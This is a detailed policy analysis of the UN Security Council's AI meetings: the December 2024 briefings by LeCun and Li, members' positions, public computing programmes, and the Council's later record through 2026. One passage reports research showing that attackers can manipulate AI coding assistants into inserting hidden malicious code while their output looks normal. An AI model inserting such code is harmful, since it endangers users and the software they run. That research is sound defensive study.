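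The usual reply to concerns about Meta's interests is that LeCun has long held these views. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that he had often dismissed existential risk, and OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* summarises a *TIME* interview in which he called the idea "preposterous". This shows that he did not invent his position for the Council, but not that his views are independent of Meta's interests, because he was already its chief AI scientist at the time.

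LeCun's conduct since leaving Meta is better evidence of his motives. He repeated almost the same speech at the UN in June 2026, when Meta no longer paid him and its newest main model was closed. He also said openly that he had failed to persuade Meta's leaders. His support for open models therefore appears to be sincere, although Meta plainly benefited from it in 2024.

LeCun now has a different interest. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He told the UN audience that the company is based on the hypothesis that AI needs another revolution to cope with the real world. If investors and governments share his low opinion of language models, they have more reason to support his alternative. He also advises the AI Alliance on science, and Project Tapestry would suffer if governments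 restricted open weights.

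## Fei-Fei Li, December 2024: public investment and a shared research institute

Fei-Fei Li spoke directly after LeCun. Her best-known work is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that researchers used in 2012 to show how well deep learning could recognise images. She objected to a few large corporations and "select nations" doing most of the innovating, whereas LeCun had objected to a handful of companies controlling what people read. She wanted governments to counter this by investing in AI as well as regulating it, and also to build a research institute together and base their policies on evidence.

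### From unequal access to instability

Li connected her proposals to peace and security twice. She first said that the public sector must lead because the same AI abilities can help or harm. Public investment can pay for researchers who study the harms and have no product to sell, but it does not in itself prevent misuse, since governments can misuse AI too.

According to the UN Security Council record, Li also said that giving everyone fair access to AI tools, training and infrastructure was "a matter of global stability" as well as fairness, because training AI takes so much computing power and data that whole regions could fall behind. She did not explain how unequal access would lead to instability. Guterres had made the same connection a few minutes earlier, and Russia and Algeria made it later in the meeting, also without evidence.

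Research on civil war supports part of the claim. Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug found in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) that conflict is more likely where whole ethnic groups are much poorer than the rest of the country or have no share in power. Li was talking mainly about inequality between countries, for which there is less evidence. Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, so AI could reduce conflict if it made them richer. That would take decades, however, and is a better argument for action by a development bank than by the Security Council, which deals with crises.

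Access also has little to do with some of the most dangerous rivalries. Competition between the United States and China worries other states because those two countries have the most advanced AI. Wider access could even add to the danger by giving more people the abilities that Li said could be misused.

Li asked for training and equipment, but she could have made a stronger case by arguing that countries need them to defend themselves. A country without its own specialists will struggle to tell whether a recording of its president is fake, secure its hospitals' computers or check a foreign supplier's promises. Training and equipment would help with all of these within a few years.

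She said almost nothing about weapons, although Guterres had just spent much of his speech on military AI. Her closest reference was to "the misuse of autonomous systems", which she listed with biased algorithms and disinformation as risks that researchers do not yet fully understand. She did not mention nuclear weapons, human control over the use of force, or the possibility that people might lose control of AI.

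The omission is surprising because computer vision, her own field, has obvious military uses. Li told the Council about robots that cross disaster zones to save lives, and similar robots could cross a battlefield. In 2018, when she was a chief scientist at Google's cloud division, thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. Governments buy weapons, and more public investment would not settle what their armies may do with such systems.

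### The American research resource

Li's example of public investment was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then a pilot programme. It gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data, AI models and training provided by federal agencies and private companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, runs the programme.

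Li had served on the task force that designed the programme, and Russell Wald, policy director of the Stanford institute she co-directs, says that the institute's proposal had been a blueprint for it (Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023)). University researchers like her also stand to gain from such spending. She also had a commercial interest in World Labs, which she co-founded in 2024 to develop "spatial intelligence", AI that understands three-dimensional space. She told the Council that this technology was her recent focus, but neither Blinken's introduction nor the list of posts in her published text includes the company. Her proposals would not have favoured World Labs as directly as LeCun's favoured Meta.

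The task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. Every two years, $750 million would go to new equipment to keep the system up to date. Running the programme would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, according to the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). This was a large sum for university research but small compared with the industry's spending, as Meta's capital investment in 2025 alone was about $72 billion.

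The pilot started in January 2024 under Biden's executive order on AI and continued after Trump revoked the order. NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how one team used it to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. This is the best evidence for Li's argument that public computing serves security, because a company has less reason to look for and publish such a flaw in its own product.

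That month NSF also announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with a partner in Texas. It will run a single portal for users and coordinate the computing providers. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought the operating body would need. The computing itself is funded separately, and in August NSF announced a further $100 million for state and regional computing hubs (NSF).

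The resource still has no basis in law. In April 2026, four senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* noted that earlier attempts had failed despite bipartisan and industry support. In September, MeriTalk still described the programme as a pilot without permanent status. NSF calls it a long-term national capability, but a later administration could end it without needing Congress to repeal a law.

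It also relies on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the first contributors, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). A company can donate computing time one year and stop the next. Wald's institute had calculated that government-owned machines in continuous use would cost a seventh as much as renting the same capacity from cloud companies, which is a good reason for the government to buy its own.

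In July 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion for AI in science, while federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Li had asked for investment in basic research, education and AI together, so funding AI by cutting other science would meet only part of her request.

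Nothing came of her main request to the Council, that this effort "be scaled globally". The task force had allowed access only to users who live in the United States or work with American organisations. NSF now presents the programme as a way to keep the country ahead in a "global AI race", so it has little reason to share the computers with other countries.

### Public computing in other countries

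Other governments have built or paid for AI computing too, though the main programmes were under way before Li spoke:

- The European Union chose its first seven "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, nine days before her briefing. It had nineteen by October 2025.
- Britain announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, in 2023 and opened it fully in July 2025.
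- India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024. Part of the money subsidises AI chips that universities and start-ups can rent.
- Canada set aside up to 2 billion Canadian dollars for AI computing in its 2024 budget.

Li was therefore recommending something that many governments already wanted. But they built these programmes mainly for their own researchers and companies, and the governments that can afford a supercomputer are rarely those most at risk of being left behind. India is a partial exception, since it has many poor people and a large technology industry. If every rich country copied the American programme, the gap that Li called a threat to stability could grow.

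One alternative is to make AI that needs less computing. Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, recommended this in her September 2025 briefing to the Council, according to a summary accompanying *Fei-Fei Li's Briefing to the United Nations Security Council* on the university's website. Smaller models would help countries that will never own a large data centre, although the best-equipped laboratories could use the same methods to get further ahead.

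### A multilateral institute

Li's second proposal was a network of research hubs in which countries would pool their experts and resources. It would advance the technology and "set global norms" for responsible AI, rooted in democratic values and a commitment to peace and security. The official record refers to it generically as "a multilateral AI research institute". Her own text, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024), uses that phrase as a proper name, abbreviated MAIRI, and links to a detailed plan.

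Eight researchers, most of them at Stanford, had published that plan in May 2022 in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues). Li was not one of them. They took the idea from an American commission on AI and national security, which had recommended it in 2021. The paper proposed a laboratory at an American university with the NSF as its main sponsor. The United States would pay the start-up costs and choose the first partners. Members would then contribute money, equipment, data or staff according to their means. Their governments would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

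The most useful part of the plan is a founding agreement on data, intellectual property and research security. Scientists in different countries often have to renegotiate these terms for each project, and a standard set would let them start sooner. Visiting researchers could also train at the institute and take their skills home.

The plan fits badly with Li's remarks about leaving no country behind, made to a Council that included China, Russia and Sierra Leone. It was for "like-minded" allies, and one of its aims was to strengthen American leadership. The nine existing partners it named as easy for the United States to approach were all rich democracies, such as Japan, Canada and Germany. An institute of allies might do good research and agree on norms quickly, but the states outside would have little reason to accept those norms. If China and Russia joined, the members might not agree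 on what "democratic values" require.

Li did not say whether the institute should include both American and Chinese scientists or only those from allied countries, and the choice affects what it could do for peace. Joint work between American and Chinese scientists might reduce mistrust, as contacts between American and Soviet physicists did during the Cold War. An institute limited to allies would more likely help one side compete.

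Nobody has founded MAIRI. The Council took no step towards it, and the American government, which was supposed to pay for its launch, has since rejected global governance of AI. Parts of the idea exist elsewhere:

- The European Commission started RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing, data and talent for AI in science, in November 2025. The pilot received a little over €100 million. It is the closest to a shared research institute, but it is a European project.
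- The International Computation and AI Network, which Swiss universities and their partners launched in January 2024, helps researchers in Africa and elsewhere use European supercomputers. It comes closest to Li's aim of wider access but is small.
- The network of AI safety institutes develops common testing methods, but it has no joint laboratory.

LeCun's Project Tapestry also pools resources across borders, in its case to train one model. None of these combines large-scale research, broad membership and the authority to set norms, and broad membership is hard to combine with that authority.

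### Evidence as a reason to act or to wait

Li's third proposal was for governments to base AI policy on rigorous research. She said much remains unknown about the scale of risks such as bias and disinformation, and called for a global research agenda to fill the gaps. She presented this as a bridge between developers and policymakers. It could improve security because governments could focus on the dangers that turn out to be serious, and rivals might find it easier to agree on measurements than on intentions.

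The nearest thing to such an agenda is the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, in which scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, listed priorities for AI safety research. It has no budget. The UN's new scientific panel assesses existing research rather than setting an agenda for new work. The American government has cut some of the work that Li's proposal depends on. Government Executive reports that the NSF grants cancelled from April 2025 included projects on detecting deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings. That research could have helped measure the disinformation risk she described as poorly understood.

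Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a call for more evidence can also become a reason to do nothing. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof lets them decide how long it waits. Tobacco companies used doubts about the science to delay regulation for decades. Some harms may also be so large that waiting to observe them before acting would be too dangerous.

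Li's record lends the objection some support. In August 2024 she wrote in *Fortune* against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. She argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month and asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on what the state should do instead. She was doing this work when she briefed the Council.

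Her best reply is in the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). Li and her colleagues argued that evidence includes experiments, simulations and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. They also cited the tobacco case as a reason to make companies disclose early what they know. They recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders test the models. Li also co-wrote an article in *Science* that summer that gave similar advice. On this view, governments should pass some laws now because those laws will produce the missing evidence.

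California adopted much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The law is milder than the bill Li opposed and came a year later, so her critics can say that the search for better evidence delayed and weakened regulation. Her supporters can answer that a milder law is better than a bill the governor vetoed.

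The reply rebuts the charge that evidence-based policy means waiting, but it does not settle how much evidence should be enough to stop a company from releasing a model, which is where the two sides differ most. Li did not make this reply to the Council or propose a threshold for evidence. She urged the Council to act "with urgency and unity" but did not name anything that it should do itself.

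## How the members answered in December 2024

Ten of the fifteen members that answered LeCun and Li had also been on the Council in July 2023. Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and South Korea had joined since. Brazil and Ghana, which had wanted the wider UN membership to lead on AI, had left. Russia was again the only member to say that the subject did not belong in the Council, while eight others saw some role for the Council in dealing with it.

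### What they wanted the Council to do

The table sorts the statements in the UN Security Council record by what each member said about the Council itself.

| Position on the Council's role | Members |
|---|---|
| It should help set, update and eventually enforce norms | United States |
| It should deal with AI in the conflicts, missions or sanctions it already handles | France, Slovenia |
| It should follow science systematically or seek expert advice | Japan, Sierra Leone, Switzerland |
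| It should lead or advance proposals, but no specific task | Guyana, Mozambique |
| No stated view on the Council's role | Algeria, China, Ecuador, Malta, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| It is the wrong place to discuss AI | Russia |

Blinken proposed the largest role for the Council. He said it had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that members should now use their collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". His proposal went well beyond his own concept note, whose reported questions did not mention the Council.

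The Council can enforce rules by imposing sanctions that every UN member must apply. But most of the norms Blinken listed were voluntary, such as promises by American companies, a G7 code of conduct for developers and military guidelines that nearly sixty governments had accepted. The Council would have to pass a resolution making them binding before it could enforce them, which Blinken did not propose and Russia or China could veto.

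France and Slovenia made smaller requests that would be easier to carry out. The French representative, Dharmadhikari, wanted the Council to consider AI when it discusses peacekeeping and to explore using it to monitor sanctions. Software could, for example, search satellite images for ships carrying forbidden cargo. But better tools would not solve the main problem with the sanctions on North Korea, which no longer had an expert panel to monitor them because Russia had vetoed its renewal in March 2024.

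Slovenia's representative, Blokar Drobič, wanted members to respond to AI's risks under existing mandates and in debates on particular countries and themes. She said the risks were already real in Gaza, where AI was reportedly identifying targets in densely populated residential areas and many civilians had died. Guyana's ambassador, Rodrigues-Birkett, also mentioned reports of drones monitoring and sometimes attacking civilians. She was referring to the Middle East according to the official record, but to the Occupied Palestinian Territory according to the United Nations press summary.

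Slovenia's proposal would also be hard to apply to Gaza. ABC News' *Blinken announces aid for Sudan and talks about AI risks* noted that the United States had often vetoed texts condemning Israel's conduct there. Slovenia could mention Gaza at a general meeting on AI because the meeting took no decisions, but in the Council's debates on Gaza, the American veto would limit what members could do about AI targeting.

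Switzerland and Japan both cited the Council's October presidential statement on science. The Swiss state secretary, Gürber, wanted the Council to anticipate the effects of technology better and "act preventively". He also said that Switzerland and a Geneva foundation had built an AI tool for searching the records of ten Council meetings. Japan's ambassador, Yamazaki (2024), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* that the Council "needs to systematically consider" how science and technology affect peace. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Kanu, recalled that his country, Slovenia and Switzerland had urged the Council in October to seek expert advice and work with research institutions. This was close to the purpose of Zeng's working group, but none of the three proposed a body to do it.

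Britain did not give the Council a task either, but Kariuki said in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* that Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that AI is a global issue and that the Council should not monopolise it. He said the Summit of the Future, held that September, had already outlined the UN's arrangements for AI, which did not include the Council. He was right about the scientific panel and the global dialogue, the two new bodies that states had promised at the summit. But Security Council Report notes that states also committed there to keep assessing the risks of military AI, and that commitment does not exclude the Council.

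For military questions Nebenzia preferred the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, although he admitted that it had not even agreed on terminology. Russia can block a result there, as it can in the Council. He also thought it too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. Russia was isolated on this point, since according to Security Council Report every other Council member had voted in committee that autumn for a General Assembly draft on military AI.

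### The United States, China and Russia

Nebenzia called the American concept note "quite entertaining". He accused the United States of designing a system to govern AI while making sure that some industries and states would escape it. In his view, it had done the same with world trade, first helping to write the rules and then blocking the World Trade Organization when American dominance declined.

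As an example from AI, he said that on 11 December the United States had blacklisted four more Russian information technology companies, including NtechLab, a maker of facial recognition software that had once beaten a Google team in a competition. He presented this as a way to get rid of competitors, contrary to the fair and non-discriminatory business environment that a US-sponsored General Assembly resolution had called for.

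The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) shows that Russia's UN envoy was only half right about the companies. The US Commerce Department rule named four Russian firms, but only NtechLab and one other make facial recognition software. The department said the Russian government used those two firms' products to track peaceful protesters and activists. It listed the other two for supplying Myanmar's armed forces with parts that helped them attack civilians from the air. Sending a listed firm goods covered by American export rules requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. TASS's *Russia’s UN envoy criticizes US for double standards on AI technologies* repeated the figure of four technology companies without giving the American reasons.

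Blinken had just told the Council that repressive regimes use AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. He did not name Russia, but the accusation closely matches the one against NtechLab. A sanction can both punish abuse and weaken a competitor, so the official explanation does not disprove Nebenzia's suspicion. But two of the four firms did not sell AI, so competition in AI is a poor explanation for the list as a whole.

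China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complained about similar restrictions without naming the United States. He opposed "small cliques that target certain countries", ideological barriers to technology, and "small enclaves with high walls", and said that AI was not a cake for a few people to share. He did not mention that the United States had tightened its controls on exports of chip-making equipment and advanced memory chips to China seventeen days earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) also announced measures against two Chinese firms, one of them for surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities, and Fu did not mention those either.

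China and the United States were nevertheless more polite to each other than either was to Russia. Blinken acknowledged China's Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. He and Fu cited the November meeting in Lima where presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zeng had asked for such human control in July 2023, when neither China nor the United States mentioned nuclear weapons in its statement.

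The pledge covers only the decision to launch, so a government could keep it while using AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response. Overload, the problem Zeng had raised, might lead an officer to simply accept the software's advice. Guterres went further and said that states must avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs".

Nebenzia did not join the pledge. The closest he came was saying that AI must not dominate human beings and human values, and that he was sure everyone could agree on this. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022 but did not repeat it at the session. The five permanent members therefore came close to a common position on nuclear weapons but did not state one.

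### Access, funding and binding rules

Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone were more concerned about being left behind. Algeria's ambassador, Bendjama, said the gap in AI was a question of "sovereignty itself", because countries without the technology would find it harder to decide their own future. He wanted developing countries to help design international mechanisms for AI security expertise, and to receive training and digital infrastructure. Kanu of Sierra Leone added that countries needed local experts, regulators and laws as well as imported technology.

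Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global AI fund, which the High-level Advisory Body had recommended in September. None of the richer members promised to pay into it. They described their own programmes instead:

- Britain had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries.
- The United States was working with technology companies on training, local data sets and tools for developers.
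- South Korea planned training programmes for the following year.
- China had an action plan for building skills, and Russia promised technical assistance and joint projects.

A government that runs its own programme chooses the recipients and gets the credit, which helps explain why a common fund attracted no pledges. The British sum was also tiny compared with the roughly $250 billion that, according to Nebenzia, large technology companies were planning to invest in AI infrastructure.

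Three of the five wanted legally binding rules. Mozambique's foreign minister, Dlhovo, asked for standards on using AI in armed conflict and against using it to destabilise regions. Ecuador's foreign minister, Sommerfeld Rosero, wanted a binding framework for the design and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Bendjama demanded one against the unlawful military use of AI, "not tomorrow, not next year, but now". Guyana called for appropriate global regulations and Sierra Leone for clear international standards, but neither said they should be binding.

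Bendjama cited the UN convention against cybercrime as proof that states can still agree on treaties. A committee with an Algerian chair had just completed the text. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because cybercrime treaties mainly help governments pursue criminals, whereas a treaty on military AI would restrict governments' own armed forces. Governments with the most advanced systems would have the most to lose by signing.

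Ecuador may also have wanted a new institution, but the records of its statement differ. In the official record, Sommerfeld Rosero hopes for "a new international regulatory body" for the physical products that make up AI, presumably chips and other hardware. The United Nations' automatic transcript has the interpreter saying "a new international body of regulations", meaning a set of rules. The second reading fits the rest of her statement better, because she went on to discuss the emerging legal regime and did not mention who would run an institution.

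Kanu of Sierra Leone reported that in June the African Union's Peace and Security Council had asked for a comprehensive study of what AI means for peace, stability and democracy in Africa. He also thought AI could help mediators find points of agreement between the parties to a conflict, or warn of trouble by detecting troop movements and disruptions to trade.

### How much they took from LeCun and Li

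Fourteen of the fifteen members acknowledged the specialists, two more than in 2023. Nine named them: Algeria, Britain, China, Guyana, Japan, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, South Korea and the United States. Ecuador, France, Malta, Russia and Switzerland thanked the briefers or speakers without naming them, and Mozambique thanked only Guterres. Some acknowledgements were reserved. Algeria had "listened carefully" to LeCun and Li, and Sierra Leone "took note" of their contributions, a phrase diplomats use to avoid agreeing or disagreeing.

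No member mentioned LeCun's proposal for a jointly trained open model or Li's for a research institute, and none referred to open-source or open-weight models. Blinken did not mention the National AI Research Resource, although Li had just presented it as an American example for the world. China made the only reference to open source by a member at either session, in July 2023, when it described open source as a principle of its national AI plan.

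Only two members attributed a point to the specialists, and both points were general. Blinken said "as we just heard" when he described AI's potential for good, and used similar words about its dangers. Kanu credited the briefers and other members with the view that AI holds promise for development and peace. Seven members cited Guterres or one of his papers. South Korea's representative, Hwang, took from Henry Kissinger's last book the argument that AI could challenge the whole international system, which was more specific than anything members took from LeCun or Li.

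Some statements resembled the briefings without crediting them. Japan and Switzerland wanted different countries' AI rules to be compatible, and France warned against fragmented rules. This was half of what LeCun had asked for, but the three countries did not connect it with open models, and the concept note had already raised the problem. Nebenzia wanted algorithms to be open and to respect each country's culture, which sounds like LeCun's case for diverse assistants. But Nebenzia tied this to national identity and traditions, whereas LeCun wanted to stop a few companies from controlling what people read.

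The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Statement at the UNSC Briefing* (2024), a joint text by eight Nordic and Baltic countries without seats on the Council, described the present as an age in which AI enhances human intelligence. This also nearly matches LeCun, who had said that AI would "amplify" human intelligence, but the phrase is common enough that the match could be a coincidence.

Members mostly did not address LeCun's views on the risks of AI. He had called predictions of a flood of AI disinformation overblown, but ten members listed false or manipulated information among their concerns. Slovenia, citing Guterres, described AI as an "existential threat" as well as the greatest opportunity, although LeCun had said he saw no evidence of existential risk in current systems.

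Hwang came closest to disagreeing directly with LeCun, who had assured the Council that superintelligent systems would remain under control. Hwang called AI a potentially unpredictable and boundless threat, and warned that danger could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people who abuse it. He did not mention LeCun's assurance or explain why he thought otherwise.

Guyana made the only request that could have led the Council to consider the specialists' ideas again. Rodrigues-Birkett urged the Council to consider how it could "advance the recommendations, including those proposed at today's meeting". She did not say which recommendations she meant, and the phrase covers those of Guterres and the members as well as LeCun's and Li's. No other delegation took up her request.

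The format again discouraged exchange, and nobody questioned the specialists. According to the automatic transcript, Li, who took part by video, apologised that she would have to leave, though the official record omits this. Members also had little to respond to in the proposals, because neither specialist had asked for a Council decision. In 2023 Switzerland had quoted Zeng and tried to build on what Clark had said, but in 2024 no member quoted either specialist.

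### The states that spoke at both sessions

The second table compares what the ten returning members said about the Council's role, using the UN Security Council record for 2023.

| Member | July 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep discussing when and how to act on misuse | Help set, update and eventually enforce norms |
| France | No stated view | Consider AI in peacekeeping and sanctions |
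| Mozambique | No stated view | Lead efforts to make AI a force for peace |
| Japan | Use AI in the Council's own work | Follow science and technology systematically |
| Switzerland | Monitor AI and anticipate risks | Anticipate risks and act preventively |
| Russia | No convincing reason to discuss AI there | Wrong place to discuss AI |
| China | Study AI in conflict situations | No stated view |
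| Malta | Push for strong governance and anticipate threats | No stated view |
| Ecuador | Not neglect the "robotization of conflicts" | No stated view |
| United Kingdom | AI will affect the Council's work | No stated view |

Four members asked more of the Council than they had in 2023 and four stopped assigning it a role, so the session did not show a general move towards Council action. Switzerland kept its position, and Russia objected more firmly. In 2023 Russia had said that the Council was not an obvious choice, partly because too little was known about AI. In 2024 it objected that AI concerns every state, which learning more about AI would not change.

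A delegation's silence about the Council's role is weaker evidence than a stated position, because a delegation could answer the concept note's questions without discussing the Council. The speakers had also changed in every case except Malta's. Its ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, had made the strongest case for the Council in 2023 but did not mention the Council's role in 2024. She also softened her demand on lethal autonomous weapons from a ban to "adequate regulation".

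China may have stayed silent because it had a better alternative in the General Assembly, where by December 2024 it had its own resolution and a group of supporting states. Fu wanted the UN, as the most universal organisation, to be the main channel for governing AI. He also dropped Zhang Jun's "pause button", though he still insisted on testing and human control.

Returning members expressed less fear about the distant future than they had in 2023. Mozambique no longer spoke of a treaty that would depend on AI proving to be an existential risk. It now wanted binding rules for AI in armed conflict regardless of that risk. Ecuador did not raise the problem of aligning AI with human goals again. Hwang and Blokar Drobič, who did raise long-term fears in 2024, both represented new members.

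Britain, which had a new government, changed its tone most. Kariuki spent most of his statement on opportunities and, unlike Cleverly in 2023, mentioned neither disinformation nor weapons of mass destruction. He closed with almost the same sentence as Cleverly, saying that states must meet AI's opportunities and challenges "decisively and optimistically", but left out Cleverly's call for global unity on essential principles.

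In 2023 Russia had called Meta an extremist company. In December 2024 Nebenzia thanked the briefers, who included Meta's chief AI scientist, and mentioned the company only in a list of big investors. He criticized the American government instead.

When the Council debated AI again in September 2025, members still disagreed over whether AI governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. By then, Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique and Switzerland had left the Council, their terms having ended twelve days after LeCun and Li spoke in December 2024. Three of those five were among the eight members that had wanted the Council to play a part.

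## What the Security Council did about AI afterwards

The Security Council held meetings on AI every year after July 2023, but through September 2026 it had not given AI its own agenda item or adopted a text devoted to it.

### The missing agenda item

South Korea's formal AI meeting in 2025 took place under the same general agenda item as the two earlier sessions. In its March 2026 study, Security Council Report blames the Council's irregular attention to technology partly on the lack of a dedicated agenda item and a regular reporting cycle. In September 2025 Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General and wanted AI-related risks on the agenda, but by March 2026 the Council had arranged neither.

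A formal agenda item on AI might have changed less than Slovenia hoped, judging by the Council's record on small arms. In 1999 the Netherlands convened a ministerial debate headed "Small arms", which made them a formal agenda item. The Council adopted six presidential statements on them by 2007, then largely neglected the subject for several years. It adopted its first general resolution on small arms only in 2013. It did more in conflicts already on its agenda, where it imposed arms embargoes, appointed experts to trace violations and had peacekeepers help manage weapons. Security Council Report suggests this history as a comparison for cyber threats. The comparison fits AI less well, because inspectors cannot seize every copy of a program the way they can seize a rifle.

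### The meetings

The table lists the main meetings on AI, or on science and technology more broadly, that followed the British session, except the one LeCun and Li addressed. The entries up to 2025 come from an inventory by Security Council Report.

| Date | Convener or presidency | Format | Subject | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | AI, hate speech and disinformation | None |
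| 17 May 2024 | Switzerland | Arria-formula meeting | Science for peace and security | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Briefing | Scientific developments | Presidential statement |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France, South Korea | Arria-formula meeting | Safe and trustworthy AI | None |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI and international peace and security | None |
| 2 September 2026 | France | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts | None reported |
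| 11 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Terrorism, including terrorists' use of AI and drones | Presidential statement due that day |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Safety risks of the most capable AI | None reported |

The December 2023 meeting followed most directly from the British session in July. Albania and the UAE, which had both heard Clark and Zeng at that session, chose disinformation as its topic, the concern members had shared most widely in July. Britain's speaker in December explicitly linked the two meetings.

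The Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 helped prepare Council members for the formal meetings on AI that followed. South Korea chaired a debate in September 2025, and France chaired a briefing in 2026. Security Council Report considers informal meetings useful because members can learn about a subject and talk to technical experts before they have to defend a position on the record.

South Korea's debate in September 2025 was the Security Council's first open debate on AI, so states without a seat on the Council could speak. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it, and Guterres, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi gave briefings, according to CADE. Guterres told members that AI was "no longer a distant horizon" (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). Lee recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was the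 new threat of nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center.

With wider participation, this session produced more specific ideas than the two earlier ones. Morocco suggested that the Council model its response to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups on resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups. Singapore thought the Council could coordinate responses to conflicts that AI had made worse. Somalia wanted regular monitoring of new threats. China urged the Council to give priority to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Russia again questioned how AI in general related to the Council's mandate. By March 2026 none of these ideas had led to a Council text.

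The meeting of 2 September 2026 was an informal interactive dialogue, a private conversation between Council members and invited guests. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, it covered practical applications of AI, which Japan had recommended to the Council in July 2023.

Security Council Report counts 23 meetings specifically on technology between 2016 and 2025 and says that nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings. But its list contains thirteen of these (57%), or fourteen informal meetings (61%) if one informal dialogue is included. Five of the 23 meetings were about AI, all in or after July 2023. Formal meetings also became more common, rising from three of the twelve technology meetings before the British session to six of the eleven from that session onwards.

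### What the Council agreed on

The closest the Council has come to a decision on AI is its presidential statement of 21 October 2024 (S/PRST/2024/6), which concerns science in general. Switzerland drafted it, and all the members, including Russia, accepted it. In it, the Council says that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, recognises that they bring both promise and risks for peace, and commits to taking scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". The statement is the only text the Council has adopted on technology as a subject in its own right.

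To reach that agreement, members removed most of the practical content. Besides the passages on expert advice mentioned in the section on Zeng, they removed a sentence encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts, according to Security Council Report. Such coverage would have given the Council regular information without a new body or agenda item. They also removed a reference to anticipating the effects of science, although Switzerland had titled the meeting "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security".

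The same study includes a compilation of Council language on technology, which quotes sixteen adopted texts, from a 2001 counter-terrorism resolution to a 2025 resolution on South Sudan. The quoted passages mention the internet, drones, social media and "new and emerging technologies", but none of them names AI. The compilation is preliminary and gives only extracts, so it may omit a stray reference to AI.

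The Council has dealt with technology most consistently in its work on terrorism, largely through its Counter-Terrorism Committee. In October 2022, nine months before Clark and Zeng spoke, the committee promised non-binding guidance on terrorists' use of new technologies. It issued principles on drones in December 2023 and on new financial technologies in January 2025. As of March 2026, it had not issued a third set, on the internet and other communications technology. The committee's staff also follow terrorists' use of generative AI and deepfakes.

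On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, the Council held a briefing that was expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that negotiations on the statement had been tense, partly because of the wording on new technology. Since all fifteen members oppose terrorism, this difficulty suggests that a text on AI alone would be much harder to agree on.

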